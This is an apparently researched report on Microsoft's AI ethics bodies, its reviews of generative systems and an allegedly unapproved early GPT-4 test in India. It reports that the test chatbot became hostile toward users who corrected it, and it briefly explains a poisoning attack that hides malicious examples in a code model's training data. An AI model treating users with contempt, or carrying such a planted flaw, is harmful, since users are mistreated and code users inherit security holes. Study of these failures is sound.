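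Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither idea before the launch. Microsoft said it had modified the tool in response to the memo and that its responsible AI team had done further work. Both accounts could be true, because Microsoft may have made other changes, though it did not tell Platformer what they were. The memo apparently influenced the product, but the people who wrote it could not insist on the two precautions they wanted.

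The evidence about the reorganisation is unusually good because it includes a recording of the executive, Montgomery, explaining it. Microsoft's reasons for dismissing the last seven people are less clear, because the company was cutting 10,000 jobs at the time and Montgomery had given his explanation months earlier. There is no sign that Aether or ORA took part in the decision or tried to prevent it.

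### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

In December 2023 Shane Jones, a senior software engineer at Microsoft, found a way to bypass some of the safeguards on DALL-E 3, the OpenAI image model that Microsoft used in Copilot Designer, a public image generator. Jones did not work on the product and was testing it in his own time. When he told Microsoft about the problem, the company told him to report it to OpenAI himself, which he did.

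Jones's later complaint was mainly about what Copilot Designer did when users weren't trying to get around its safeguards. He described the problems in Jones (2024), *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, a letter to a committee of Microsoft's board on 6 March. If a user typed only "car accident", the product sometimes added a woman in her underwear to the image. It also produced realistic pictures of teenagers with assault rifles. Jones sent the directors more than 200 examples of images that concerned him.

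Jones wanted Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer until it had better safeguards. When the company refused, he suggested adding warnings and raising the age rating of its Android app from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". Microsoft did neither and continued to advertise Copilot with the slogan "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device." These decisions were apparently up to the managers responsible for the product, one of whom Jones met.

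ORA was involved this time. Jones reported several problems to an email address that ORA provided for questions and concerns. He found that these messages went to five employees. People who reported problems received no tracking number, and he knew of no deadline for a reply. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that ORA did not forward complaints about the product to the product's team. If so, the people who could fix a fault might not hear about it from ORA.

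Jones contrasted this with cybersecurity, where Microsoft had a well-developed system for reporting and responding to threats. An AI complaint can be harder to settle than a software bug, since people may disagree on whether an image is harmful. But ORA could still have given each complaint a number and sent it to the product team.

Jones also tried to go around these channels. On 14 December 2023 he published a letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3. He deleted it after his manager told him that Microsoft's legal department had demanded it, and he said the department never explained why. In January he wrote to politicians, and on 14 February he posted his concerns on an internal forum, where they received more than 70,000 views. On the day he sent his letter to the board committee, he also wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers.

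Microsoft told the Associated Press that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and appreciated Jones's work in testing its technology. It said it had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels" (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). But Jones had already used at least one of those channels, and he complained that it did not work.

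Two days after Jones sent the letters, CNBC found that Microsoft had changed Copilot Designer, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). The tool now blocked "pro choice" and some other prompts that had led to disturbing images. It also refused to show teenagers or children playing assassins with assault rifles. Other problems remained, including violent pictures of car crashes and the use of Disney characters. Microsoft said it constantly monitored and adjusted its filters.

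The timing suggests that Microsoft made the changes because of the publicity, after internal complaints had failed. Jones had complained about the rifle images before 14 February and wrote that day that Microsoft still had not fixed them. Microsoft may already have been preparing the changes when the story appeared, but a coincidence seems unlikely. The changes were much smaller than the withdrawal Jones had requested. By contrast, Google had suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to create pictures of people only weeks earlier, after users complained about historically absurd results.

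Jones's account of ORA comes from one employee in an open dispute with his employer. The faults in the product are better documented, because journalists tried his prompts and OpenAI had warned that harmless requests sometimes produced sexualised images of women. Jones also said that ChatGPT, which used the same model with different safeguards, had already dealt with many of the problems in Copilot Designer. Some of the faults could therefore probably have been fixed without retraining the model.

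The complaints came after Copilot Designer launched, so the case does not show whether ORA reviewed the product beforehand or what it recommended if it did. It does suggest that in early 2024 an ORA staff member who agreed with Jones had no obvious power to take the product off the market.

### Did these bodies matter less when executives wanted something?

The cases suggest that Aether and ORA had more effect on individual sales and narrow features than on products and contracts that senior executives wanted. Eric Horvitz's 2018 claim about lost sales fits this pattern, since he said they typically involved custom projects. Microsoft's refusal to supply the police with facial recognition for traffic stops also fits.

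| Case | What was at stake for Microsoft | Known or likely role of Aether or ORA | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city cameras | One contract of unknown value | Aether probably advised | Microsoft declined the deal |
| Custom Neural Voice | Sales to customers it did not approve | Sensitive uses review contributed to the limits | Microsoft sold the product with restrictions |
| Azure Face | Some features and customers of an existing service | The Responsible AI Standard set the test | Microsoft retired the features and restricted access |
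| JEDI | A $10 billion contract | None known on the bid | Microsoft bid |
| HoloLens for the Army | A $479 million contract | None known | Microsoft kept the contract |
| AnyVision | A minority shareholding | None known | Microsoft sold its stake after an outside audit |
| Ethics and Society | The jobs of a small team | None known | Microsoft dismissed the team |
| Copilot Designer | A consumer product and its advertising | ORA received complaints | Microsoft kept the product and blocked some prompts |

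This result makes sense because refusing one customer rarely disrupts a company's strategy, whereas Microsoft had much more to lose by delaying its generative products. Platformer reported that Microsoft told investors each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

But the way these cases became public exaggerates the pattern. Microsoft announced most of the decisions that made its ethics programme look effective, while employees, campaigners and reporters publicised most of the disputes that made it look weak. If ORA had quietly persuaded Nadella to delay a product he favoured, the case might never have become public.

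Copilot Designer is the only one of the five disputes in which someone is known to have brought a complaint to ORA. The other four are poor evidence that executives rejected advice, because Aether and ORA may never have given any. They do show a different limit on the bodies' authority, which is that Microsoft could make important decisions about AI and its ethics staff without publicly involving either of them.

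The 2022 changes to Azure Face are the strongest counterexample to the idea that ORA could only influence isolated deals. Microsoft took features away from existing customers and made others apply again across a commercial service, which went further than refusing one buyer or adding a warning to a new product. It also publicly tied the decision to rules that ORA was responsible for.

There is no sign that a senior executive fought to keep emotion detection or that it was important to Microsoft's plans. The company's facial analysis had long drawn criticism, and the scientific case for this feature was weak. The changes show that ORA could use its rules to alter an established product, but not that it could do so if the chief executive was determined to stop it.

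Microsoft's 2020 refusal to sell facial recognition to American police departments affected more customers, but it is a weaker counterexample. Microsoft announced it only after two competitors had taken similar steps, as Vanian reported, and Smith himself favoured it.

Microsoft says that review affects important products as well as unusual customers. In 2021 it wrote that the sensitive uses review sometimes led to new "red lines", which apply to later cases. It also said that teams that had worried responsible AI would limit them found that it led to better products. On this view, which Custom Neural Voice supports, counting refusals misses much of the benefit, because a good review changes a product early enough that nobody has to cancel it.

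Microsoft said in its 2025 report that its reviews and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) had covered every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI service and every release of Phi, its own family of small models. If so, reviewers were examining the products that executives cared about most, at least by the period the report covers.

However, a body that can examine a product cannot necessarily stop it. ORA did not delay or prevent a launch over Nadella's or Scott's objections in any of these eight cases. Such a case would be the best evidence against the pattern.

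## Which generative systems were reviewed before Bing Chat?

Microsoft's ethics advisers examined at least two generative systems before Bing Chat opened to the public in February 2023. Aether studied GitHub Copilot, which writes computer code, and GPT-4, the OpenAI language model behind Bing Chat, and advised the teams building products with them. Microsoft also vetted customers who wanted to use an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-3, through its Azure cloud service, and could reject them. There is no public evidence that Aether or any similar body reviewed Zo, the chatbot that followed Tay.

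| System | Who examined it | What they could do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zo, launched December 2016 | No known reviewer | Unknown | Microsoft's announcement and press reports from the time |
| GPT-3 on Azure, from November 2021 | Microsoft vetted each customer's plans | Refuse a customer | Product pages and press reports from the time |
| GitHub Copilot, on general sale from June 2022 | Aether | Advise | Slides from June 2022 and a later web page |
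| GPT-4, released March 2023 | Aether, from summer 2022 | Advise | Statements by Microsoft staff in 2023 and later |

### Zo

Microsoft released its chatbot Zo on the messaging app Kik on 5 December 2016, less than nine months after it withdrew Tay. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Debuts Another Wise-Cracking Chatbot*, described the company as trying experimental chatbots again. Engineers built Zo on the same technology as Xiaoice and Rinna, Microsoft's chatbots for China and Japan, and wanted people to talk to it like a friend. Microsoft said more than 100,000 Americans had tried Zo by the time of the announcement, and over 5,000 of them had chatted with it for more than an hour. The longest conversation lasted nearly ten hours.

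The best-documented precaution, a direct response to Tay, was to keep Zo away from certain subjects. Zo refused to discuss politics, even when a user casually mentioned Donald Trump's conversation with the leader of Taiwan, as TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft's new Zo chatbot dodges politics, doesn't always make sense* (2016) reported. The precaution did not always work, since Zo later told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was violent.

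Microsoft wrote that Zo had "strong checks and balances in place" to protect it from exploitation. "Exploitation" presumably meant users manipulating the bot, so the checks were probably filters and blocked topics rather than oversight. In the announcement, Microsoft did not mention anyone outside the product team who had examined Zo or agreed to its release.

Aether is very unlikely to have formally reviewed Zo before launch, because the committee was only just taking shape and its working group did not propose criteria for sensitive uses until the following year. At least one of its founders knew about the bot, since Harry Shum, whom Nadella later credited with setting up Aether alongside Smith, spoke at the San Francisco event where Microsoft presented its plans for Zo. Aether may have discussed the chatbot before Microsoft closed it in 2019, but nobody has published evidence of this.

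Zo would have been a good candidate for review if the criteria had existed. It was designed to respond emotionally and held some people's attention for hours, including in a ten-hour conversation that Microsoft presented as an achievement in 2016. Such a bot could do psychological harm to a lonely or distressed user.

### The 2018 guidelines for chatbots

On 14 November 2018, Lili Cheng, the executive in charge of conversational AI, announced ten guidelines for designing chatbots and virtual assistants. Microsoft based them on its own work, conversations with customers, and lessons from products such as Zo and Cortana (Microsoft, 2018). Cheng's post did not mention Tay, but VentureBeat's *Microsoft's conversational AI has come a long way since Tay* (2018) treated the guidelines as part of the company's recovery from Tay.

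Accounts differ on who wrote them. Microsoft's *Summary and resources*, a training page, credits the publication to Cheng. Microsoft Research's 2019 *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* attributes it to a Microsoft advisory committee and adds that Aether hosted and coordinated the work. Most likely, a group convened by Aether prepared the text, and Cheng published it because her division made the tools outside developers used to build bots.

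In the guidelines, Microsoft told designers to make clear that users were dealing with a bot, to disclose its limits, and to pass a conversation to a person when the bot could not handle it. Designers also had to think harder about "consequential" uses, which Microsoft's *Take special care if your bot will support consequential use cases* defines as those involving services whose denial would significantly affect someone's daily life, such as healthcare or finance. For these uses, Microsoft advised having a person immediately available at all times, and perhaps not using a bot at all.

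Cheng wrote that the guidelines were "just that – guidelines", and teams did not need permission to ignore them. A year later, Microsoft's *Building responsible and trustworthy conversational AI* claimed that the guidelines had started to play a central role in the company's development work. The example was an assistant that emailed potential customers to find out whether they wanted to buy something. Before building it, the marketing team listed the tasks it should perform. They arranged for an employee to step in when the software could not work out what a customer meant, and they tracked its accuracy on a dashboard.

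This is a sensible way to build a bot with one job. Cheng's main example was a bot that takes pizza orders, which she advised should avoid race, gender, religion and politics. But a general chatbot is designed to talk about almost anything, so a rule that it should stick to its intended purpose gives little guidance.

### GPT-3 on Azure

In January 2021, Microsoft named large language models and facial recognition among the critical issues in responsible AI. It said it was engaged with these issues but would not address them directly in its description of its review programme. Ten months later, it announced that it would sell access to GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained on huge amounts of text from the internet.

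Sarah Bird, the responsible AI lead for Azure AI, warned that the training text could include vulgar language, racial stereotypes and personally identifying information, according to Microsoft's *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models*. Microsoft therefore admitted customers by invitation only. VentureBeat's *GPT-3 comes to the enterprise with Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service* reported that Microsoft would accept companies with "well-defined" uses that followed its responsible AI principles, and would monitor the service for safety.

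VentureBeat also cited research suggesting that language models might struggle with minority dialects, which could push speakers to write in a way the models handled better. A filter for offensive words would not catch this harm.

Microsoft used its first customers partly to test its safeguards. It said on its *OpenAI Service* product page, archived in February 2022, that working with a few selected customers would help ensure that the safeguards were "working in practice". It also said there that other people who wanted GPT-3 could apply to OpenAI directly, so a customer Microsoft turned away might still get the model from OpenAI.

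In May 2022 Microsoft replaced invitations to the Azure OpenAI Service with an application process, according to its *Azure OpenAI Service helps customers accelerate innovation with large AI models*. It also added software to filter harmful content and help detect abuse, as well as Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. Applicants had to specify their intended uses, and customers had to have a person check the output for accuracy before publishing it. The filters could remove sexual, violent and hateful material, but Microsoft did not want to be the only gatekeeper for content, Bird said in TechTarget's *Microsoft invites access to Azure OpenAI Service, GPT-3*.

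For at least part of the time that Microsoft restricted access to Azure OpenAI, customers had to apply twice. *Describe Azure OpenAI's access and responsible AI policies*, an undated training page, describes one registration for initial experiments and another for approval to use the finished application. The second registration addresses a weakness in the 2022 Responsible AI Standard, which explicitly required approval only before development began.

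The Azure process is the clearest case of approval power over generative AI before Bing Chat, because customers could not use the service without Microsoft's agreement. The evidence is good, since the product page and press reports date from the time and applicants would have noticed if the rules did not exist. However, the process applied to customers, and it is unclear whether Microsoft's own product teams had to pass anything similar. Microsoft has not said who judged the applications or how many they rejected. It is also unclear whether ORA put the service itself through a sensitive uses review, though the service followed Microsoft's Limited Access policy, which had grown out of such reviews.

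In January 2023 Microsoft made the service generally available and said that ChatGPT would soon join it. Customers still had to apply. According to CIO Dive, Microsoft said it might refuse, for example, a plan for an app that let users "generate unconstrained content on any topic" without logging in, because of the high potential for misuse.

The following month, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot that would talk to the public about a very wide range of subjects. It differed somewhat from the forbidden application because Microsoft began with a limited preview and filtered the replies. But a customer who proposed something so open-ended would have had to explain it to Microsoft in writing, so the company recognised the danger of unrestricted text generation before Bing Chat's launch.

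Microsoft later dropped most of this vetting. In July 2024, its *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* still made access subject to Microsoft's "sole discretion". By November, customers had to register only if they wanted to change the content filters or abuse monitoring.

### The Laser study of GitHub Copilot

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, let a limited number of programmers try Copilot from June 2021 and put it on general sale a year later. Aether carried out a Laser study of a pre-release version. According to Eric Horvitz's website, the committee gave the product team guidance months before Copilot became generally available.

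Copilot's long preview makes that claim less impressive. Aether could have started its study after outside programmers were already using the tool and still have reported months before general sale. Horvitz gives no dates for the study, so readers cannot tell whether the committee had a chance to influence the first version that outsiders used.

The study almost certainly took place, because Horvitz's slides mentioned it in June 2022, well before Bing Chat gave Microsoft a reason to emphasise its early work on generative AI. Neither the slides nor the website shows what Aether requested or whether GitHub agreed.

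Microsoft Research's *Advancing transparency* (2024) summarises later research by Aether contributors, including experiments on a risk the advisers might have worried about, the "poisoning" of software that suggests code. An attacker hides malicious examples in comments and other explanatory text in the model's training material. The model may then suggest code that looks harmless but contains a security flaw, and tools that scan the training material for dangerous code can miss the attack. Microsoft has not presented this work as a result of the Laser study, so it is not evidence of what Aether told GitHub.

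Copilot also shows why Aether might choose a Laser study over a sensitive uses review. A programming assistant's mistakes hurt people indirectly, for example when a programmer puts its faulty code into a hospital's software. Reviewers looking for a direct effect on someone's life, such as a decision about a loan or a police stop, could easily decide that Copilot did not meet the criteria for a sensitive uses review, but a Laser study does not require a system to meet them.

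### Early tests of GPT-4

Microsoft got access to an early version of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. Hanna Wallach, a researcher who studies how AI systems treat different groups of people, described Aether's first evaluation of the model in *AI Frontiers with Hanna Wallach*, a Microsoft Research podcast from September 2023. She said that Aether had begun a "rapid responsible AI evaluation" while she was away for a couple of weeks, and that a team of researchers and applied scientists had first impressions ready when she returned.

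The team found that GPT-4 was much more fluent than GPT-3 and better at reasoning. It even showed promise as a tool for identifying harmful content. But many of GPT-3's risks remained or had become worse, and there were new ones. Wallach gave these examples of the problems:

- stereotyping and demeaning groups of people
- making things up
- producing highly persuasive language
- quickly pulling together scientific and technical knowledge that could be dangerous in the wrong hands

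Wallach was particularly worried that a model could treat groups unfairly in persuasive, nuanced writing, because a subtle slur is harder to spot than a crude one. Her examples did not include hostile and manipulative replies like those some Bing Chat users received in February 2023, but she was not giving a complete list, and persuasive writing is one of the skills needed to manipulate someone.

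Wallach stressed that the evaluation was a starting point for longer work and "not intended as sort of a comprehensive assessment". She learned only a couple of months later that Microsoft was putting GPT-4 into Bing, and then began to lead research on harmful content for that product. The first evaluation therefore seems to have tested a model rather than a finished chatbot. It could not show how the model would behave with Bing's instructions, search results and filters, because the product did not yet exist in that form.

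Two other Microsoft leaders gave similar accounts in 2023. Natasha Crampton, the head of ORA, told the trade magazine *Technology Record* that Microsoft had "straightaway" assembled testers to probe the raw model. Their findings helped the company think about safeguards for using it. Brad Smith wrote that a small group of senior leaders and responsible AI experts had started using the technology early that summer. Neither named Aether in describing this work, but all three accounts probably refer to overlapping groups.

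The accounts agree closely enough that early testing very likely took place. But they all come from Microsoft and date from after Bing Chat's launch, when the company had an interest in showing that it had been careful. No memo or test report from the summer of 2022 is public.

Horvitz writes on his website that Aether studied a pre-release version of GPT-4 in a Laser study and advised the product teams months before general availability. The rapid evaluation may have begun that study or been separate from it. Horvitz does not list the recommendations, and no source describes a launch being delayed for them. By October 2022, soon after the evaluators reported their first impressions, Scott and Nadella were pressing for the fast launches that Montgomery described.

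Microsoft and OpenAI also submitted GPT-4 to their joint Deployment Safety Board, which had procedures for reviewing a model before release. This process was separate from Aether's advice.

### Has Microsoft published the findings?

Microsoft does not appear to have published a report from either Laser study. The closest thing to a published finding is Wallach's short list of risks, which she attributed to the rapid evaluation without mentioning a Laser study.

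Ece Kamar, whom Microsoft describes as a technical adviser to Aether, evaluated GPT-4 with colleagues before its release, according to Microsoft Research. She and Horvitz were among the researchers who wrote *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a long paper from March 2023 that mainly studied what an early version of GPT-4 could do. The paper is evidence that people close to Aether knew the model well, but it came out after Bing Chat's launch and doesn't record what the committee told the Bing team to fix.

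The 2024 roundup also includes a practical guide to red teaming language models, which draws on Microsoft's experience of testing them. The guide covers who should do the testing, what to test and how to record the results. Outside developers can use it, but it does not identify the failures Microsoft found in GPT-4 or their severity.

Microsoft has legitimate reasons to keep some findings secret. A list of prompts that make a model produce dangerous instructions would help the people Microsoft was trying to stop. But Microsoft could, with little risk, publish the general recommendations, the date it received them and whether it followed them. Without that information, nobody outside the company can check whether the advice was good or whether the product teams followed it.

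### Would a general chatbot have been a sensitive use in 2022?

A general chatbot met the criteria for a sensitive use in 2022, mainly because it could cause psychological injury. For example, it could reply with contempt to someone who described feeling despair, or agree that their life was worthless. This could happen without any misuse, because a person in distress might reasonably type such a message into any chatbot that accepted it. Physical injury was also possible, for example if a user followed invented medical advice.

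The argument is weaker for the other two criteria, but not trivial. A chatbot would not normally decide anyone's legal status or job prospects, but an immigrant could miss a deadline because of a false answer about visa rules, and an employer might paste in job applications and ask it to rank them. The chatbot could also affect human rights if it discriminated against a group or revealed private information from its training text.

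The answer also depends on whether the test is Horvitz's "significant probability" of serious harm or only the possibility of it. If one conversation in 100,000 seriously hurt somebody, ten million conversations would produce about 100 such cases. A team that considered only the tiny risk to an individual user might decide not to report the chatbot, a decision that would be hard to justify if it considered the harm across all users. A test of possible harm makes this mistake less likely.

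The bigger difficulty comes after a team reports a chatbot, because the sensitive uses review assesses particular uses. In the law enforcement case, the reviewers could compare a traffic stop with a prison check-in. They knew who would use the software, where, and what would happen to someone after a false match. Users might ask the same chatbot for a recipe, a poem or advice about an abusive partner. The team cannot describe every use, and users decide what to ask only after the product is released.

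Reviewers could underestimate the risk if the team gives the intended use as "answering search questions", which sounds almost harmless. If the team instead lists everything a person might type, nearly every chatbot is sensitive, and the label no longer helps reviewers decide what to fix first. Reviewers would also learn little from a past decision about a bot that served bank customers when judging one that discussed suicide, politics and chemistry. Restricting the customers or settings, which worked for Custom Neural Voice, has less effect on a product that anyone can use for anything.

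Wallach's team at Microsoft had spent eight months developing a way to measure unfair treatment by AI systems before it began work on Bing Chat. It then had to extend the method to cover open-ended text, conversations that change as they go, and types of harmful content other than unfairness.

Wallach suggested that developers specify what a product may and may not do. For example, they might let a chatbot explain stereotypes in general but not let it claim to have experienced them. Reviewers could test a chatbot against such a rule whatever people used it for. This would be a better basis for a review than a list of uses, although somebody would still have to decide whether the developer's rules were strict enough.

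A Laser study also suits a general chatbot better than a review of separate uses does, because it starts with what the technology can do. But in 2022 the Laser process had less formal power over a chatbot's release, because Aether could only advise, whereas ORA could attach requirements to a sensitive use.

A team had to complete an Impact Assessment even if its chatbot was not a sensitive use. Microsoft wrote in January 2021 that the Standard already required one. For a product based on GPT-4, the Microsoft team building the product would have had to complete the assessment, since OpenAI had built the model.

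The form's questions about intended uses fit an open-ended system badly, but a chatbot team could answer those about failures and misuse without a complete list of uses. In 2022, teams working on generative products had to rely mostly on their own imagination and their reviewers' to anticipate harms. Microsoft researchers later built AHA!, a tool that uses a language model to write short fictional scenarios about a planned system and asks people to judge them. Microsoft Research reported that, in tests, people and language models together identified a broader range of possible harms than either did alone.

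## Was the chatbot cleared before Microsoft tested it on users in India?

The chatbot was probably not cleared by the joint Microsoft-OpenAI body that was supposed to review it. In the second half of 2022, Microsoft tested an early OpenAI model, most likely a version of GPT-4, on Bing users in India. Journalists and former OpenAI insiders say the test had not been approved by the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which the two companies had created to review powerful models before release. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in India but later confirmed that it had. There is almost no public evidence on whether Microsoft's own reviewers examined the test.

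### How the Deployment Safety Board was meant to work

Microsoft described the board in its October 2023 paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft wrote that it and OpenAI had together defined "capability thresholds". A model that crossed one needed a joint review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which presumably means putting it into a product such as Bing. The thresholds are based on a model's capabilities, whereas ORA's criteria for a sensitive use are based on how a system could affect people. A very capable model would therefore need a joint review even if the first product to use it looked harmless.

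Before a review, teams at the two companies prepare documents that Microsoft calls "artefacts". These record how each company looked for risks, measured them and tried to reduce them, and may include results from red teaming or outside evaluators. For example, if testers found that a chatbot insults people who correct it, the team would measure how often this happens, then add a filter or shorten conversations to make it rarer. The board also looks for abilities that the developers did not know the model had.

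Microsoft's own review of the finished product comes afterwards, so a model that passed the joint review could still fail as part of Bing.

Microsoft did not publish the thresholds, name the board's members or explain how they reach a decision. It also did not say what happens if one company goes ahead without the other's agreement, so it is unclear whether the board had a veto. Some evidence suggests that it could withhold approval. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, OpenAI's chief executive told his directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. It may have rejected the other two or not finished reviewing them.

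The board's clearest connection with ORA is the Responsible AI Standard, which the companies used to prepare the documents. Through the standard, ORA and Aether had some indirect influence on the joint review. But Microsoft did not describe either as having a seat on the board or a role in its decisions. Approval by the board would not have counted as approval by ORA, and a sensitive uses review would not have replaced the board's review.

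Microsoft dated the board's "processes" to 2021, so the board may have got its name or final membership later. This may be why some accounts refer to a joint safety committee instead.

### The first tests of Sydney

Microsoft was testing chatbots in India before it had GPT-4. In February 2023, when the public version of Bing Chat was drawing attention for its strange replies, a spokesperson told Semafor that the company "began testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India in late 2020". Microsoft told Futurism that Sydney was an old code name for this feature and that the tests had begun "more than a year ago". The two statements are compatible, but the second makes the project sound more recent than it was.

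| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2020 | Microsoft begins testing a chat feature in India |
| 2021 | Microsoft and OpenAI establish their joint review processes |
| Summer 2022 | Microsoft gets access to an early version of GPT-4 |
| Second half of 2022 | Microsoft tests an early OpenAI model in Bing in India |
| 23 November 2022 | A user complains about the chatbot on Microsoft's support forum |
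| December 2022 to January 2023 | A second user has access to the chatbot and later reports similar problems |
| February 2023 | Microsoft launches Bing Chat |

The exact dates of the test with the early OpenAI model are not public. If the model was GPT-4, the test cannot have started before the summer of 2022, when Microsoft first got access to it.

The joint board had no rules yet during the first tests in late 2020, so the tests could not have broken any. Microsoft was still introducing the first version of its own Standard. ORA was already running sensitive uses reviews, but Microsoft has not disclosed whether the Indian chat feature went through one.

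Microsoft told Semafor that what it learned in India had informed its work on the new Bing. It also said that "past learnings" had shaped its approach to responsible AI, particularly its AI principles. Those principles date from 2018, two years before the Indian tests, so the second claim must refer to something earlier, perhaps Tay, and is not evidence that the tests changed Microsoft's review procedures.

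Engineers seem to have learned that the technology was unreliable. Jordi Ribas, a Microsoft executive working on Bing, said in Arab News' *Is Bing too belligerent?* that more than a year before the launch, the company "quickly realized" that the model it had then would not be accurate enough for search. Even in November 2022, he said, the technology "still was not at the level that we needed" because it made up wrong answers. Microsoft also wanted more time to connect it to current search results.

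Ribas's explanation of why Microsoft had waited before launching made the company look careful. But at least one person in India was using a version of the chatbot that same November.

### The complaints of late 2022

Fortune (2023) reported that a user complained about the chatbot on Microsoft's public support forum on 23 November 2022. In replies quoted by The Decoder, the chatbot insisted that something the user had apparently cited from Elon Musk's Twitter account did not exist, and called it a hoax. A second user reported similar behaviour in the same discussion. He said he had access to the bot from the second week of December until the first week of January. It had told him, "You are wrong, and I am right", and ended a series of such comparisons by pointing out that he was human and it was a bot.

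Few people outside the forum seem to have noticed these posts until February 2023, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew attention to them. Futurism and other outlets then reported that Microsoft had seen signs of trouble before the launch. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* argued that the earlier incidents called into question the ethics of releasing the product so soon. Microsoft did not comment to Fortune on the November complaint.

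The posts are probably genuine. The first appeared a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people knew what a conversation with such a system looked like. It also apparently used the name "Sidney" months before the code name became widely known. Microsoft confirmed that it had tested a chatbot in India, but did not authenticate these particular conversations.

It is harder to tell how common the problem was, because two users are a tiny sample and people who get ordinary answers rarely write to a support forum. But a hostile reply to an accurate correction is a different kind of fault from a wrong answer. Microsoft could expect people to correct a search engine, so the chatbot could turn hostile without anyone trying to misuse it.

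There is no evidence that anyone at ORA read the complaints. The forum was for customer support, and Microsoft has not disclosed whether its staff passed on reports about AI behaviour. Microsoft later listed an "incremental release strategy" among its precautions for Bing Chat, saying it could fix problems before more people were exposed to them. The Indian trial could have served that purpose only if the complaints reached people who could change the product or delay its release.

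### Evidence that the board had not approved the test

The allegation became public in June 2024, when the *New York Times* reported that Microsoft had tested an unreleased OpenAI model in India without the joint board's clearance. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told the newspaper that GPT-4 was not involved. Microsoft later reversed its position and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026).

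Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, placed this reversal after a *New Yorker* investigation in April 2026. The timing is uncertain, because Madhyamam was summarising other people's reporting and Microsoft may have corrected itself much earlier, soon after the *Times* article. Whatever the date, Microsoft's confirmation is the strongest evidence about the model, since the company had no obvious reason to contradict its own spokesman unless he had been wrong. However, as Madhyamam reported it, the confirmation did not explicitly cover the missing approval.

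Shaw's denial may have been an honest mistake. A product team can test several models under one code name, and a spokesman who asked about "the India tests" might have heard about the earlier ones. But about 18 months after the event, Microsoft's public account of a safety review was wrong on a basic fact. Either the company had no easily accessible record of which model it had shown to users, or it didn't check the record carefully before answering.

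Hagey gave a fuller account in 2025. Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster* (2025), summarising an excerpt from her book, called the India trial an "unapproved test of GPT-4" and the first time anyone had deployed the model outside OpenAI's controlled environment. OpenAI's independent directors heard about it informally. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* attributed a very similar story to the *Wall Street Journal*. It added that one director learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had attended without mentioning the test. Hagey works for the *Journal*, so these reports almost certainly draw on the same research and should count as one account.

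In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz identified the director in the *New Yorker* as Tasha McCauley. Their investigation drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI #16* quoted the passage. As McCauley was leaving the meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. In many hours of briefing, Altman had not told the directors that Microsoft had released a model there "without completing a required safety review".

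That wording is consistent with a review that had begun but not finished. Madhyamam goes further in its summary, saying the test "bypassed" the board. Starting a test a week before the reviewers reported would be a smaller failure than never telling them, but either way users would have received the model before the board agreed. No published account gives the date Microsoft submitted the model, if it did.

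Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the *New Yorker*, "It just was kind of completely ignored." He could have meant that Microsoft ignored the requirement, or that OpenAI ignored the breach once it was known. *Madhyamam* chose the second reading. If that is right, neither company imposed any visible consequence, and product teams would have learned that they could miss a joint review without much risk.

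Madhyamam also reported that OpenAI had advised against the test. This is hard to reconcile with its statement that the companies did not tell OpenAI's leadership at the time, unless "leadership" means the nonprofit's directors. Madhyamam may also have confused this advice with OpenAI's separate warning about the public launch.

### The 2026 trial

In May 2026 a jury in California heard evidence about OpenAI's safety practices in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused the company's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, as a witness. In 2024 she was on its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI, and she left after the company disbanded it, Piedmont Exedra reported.

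Campbell testified that Microsoft had released the model in India before the joint board reviewed it. She did not think this model posed a great risk, but she was concerned about the precedent, because companies would need to follow their safety procedures reliably as models became more powerful.

Her testimony is useful partly because she gave it under oath and her view of the risk did not help the side that called her. It is less clear how she knew about the test. She may have worked on the review, or she may have heard about the incident from colleagues, which would make her testimony weaker evidence for the details.

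The jury also watched parts of a recorded deposition by McCauley. She said OpenAI's directors had doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them, and described "repeated crisis events" that she attributed to his behaviour. This fits the *New Yorker*'s account of the board meeting, but Piedmont Exedra's report of the deposition did not mention India. Her testimony is therefore better evidence that Altman kept directors poorly informed than of what happened between Microsoft and the joint board.

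A second dispute at the trial, which is easy to confuse with the Indian test, took place inside OpenAI and concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model the company released in November 2023. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety board. Windows Central had earlier linked a similar allegation to GPT-4 Turbo. The dispute came about a year after the Indian test and is not evidence of what Microsoft did in 2022.

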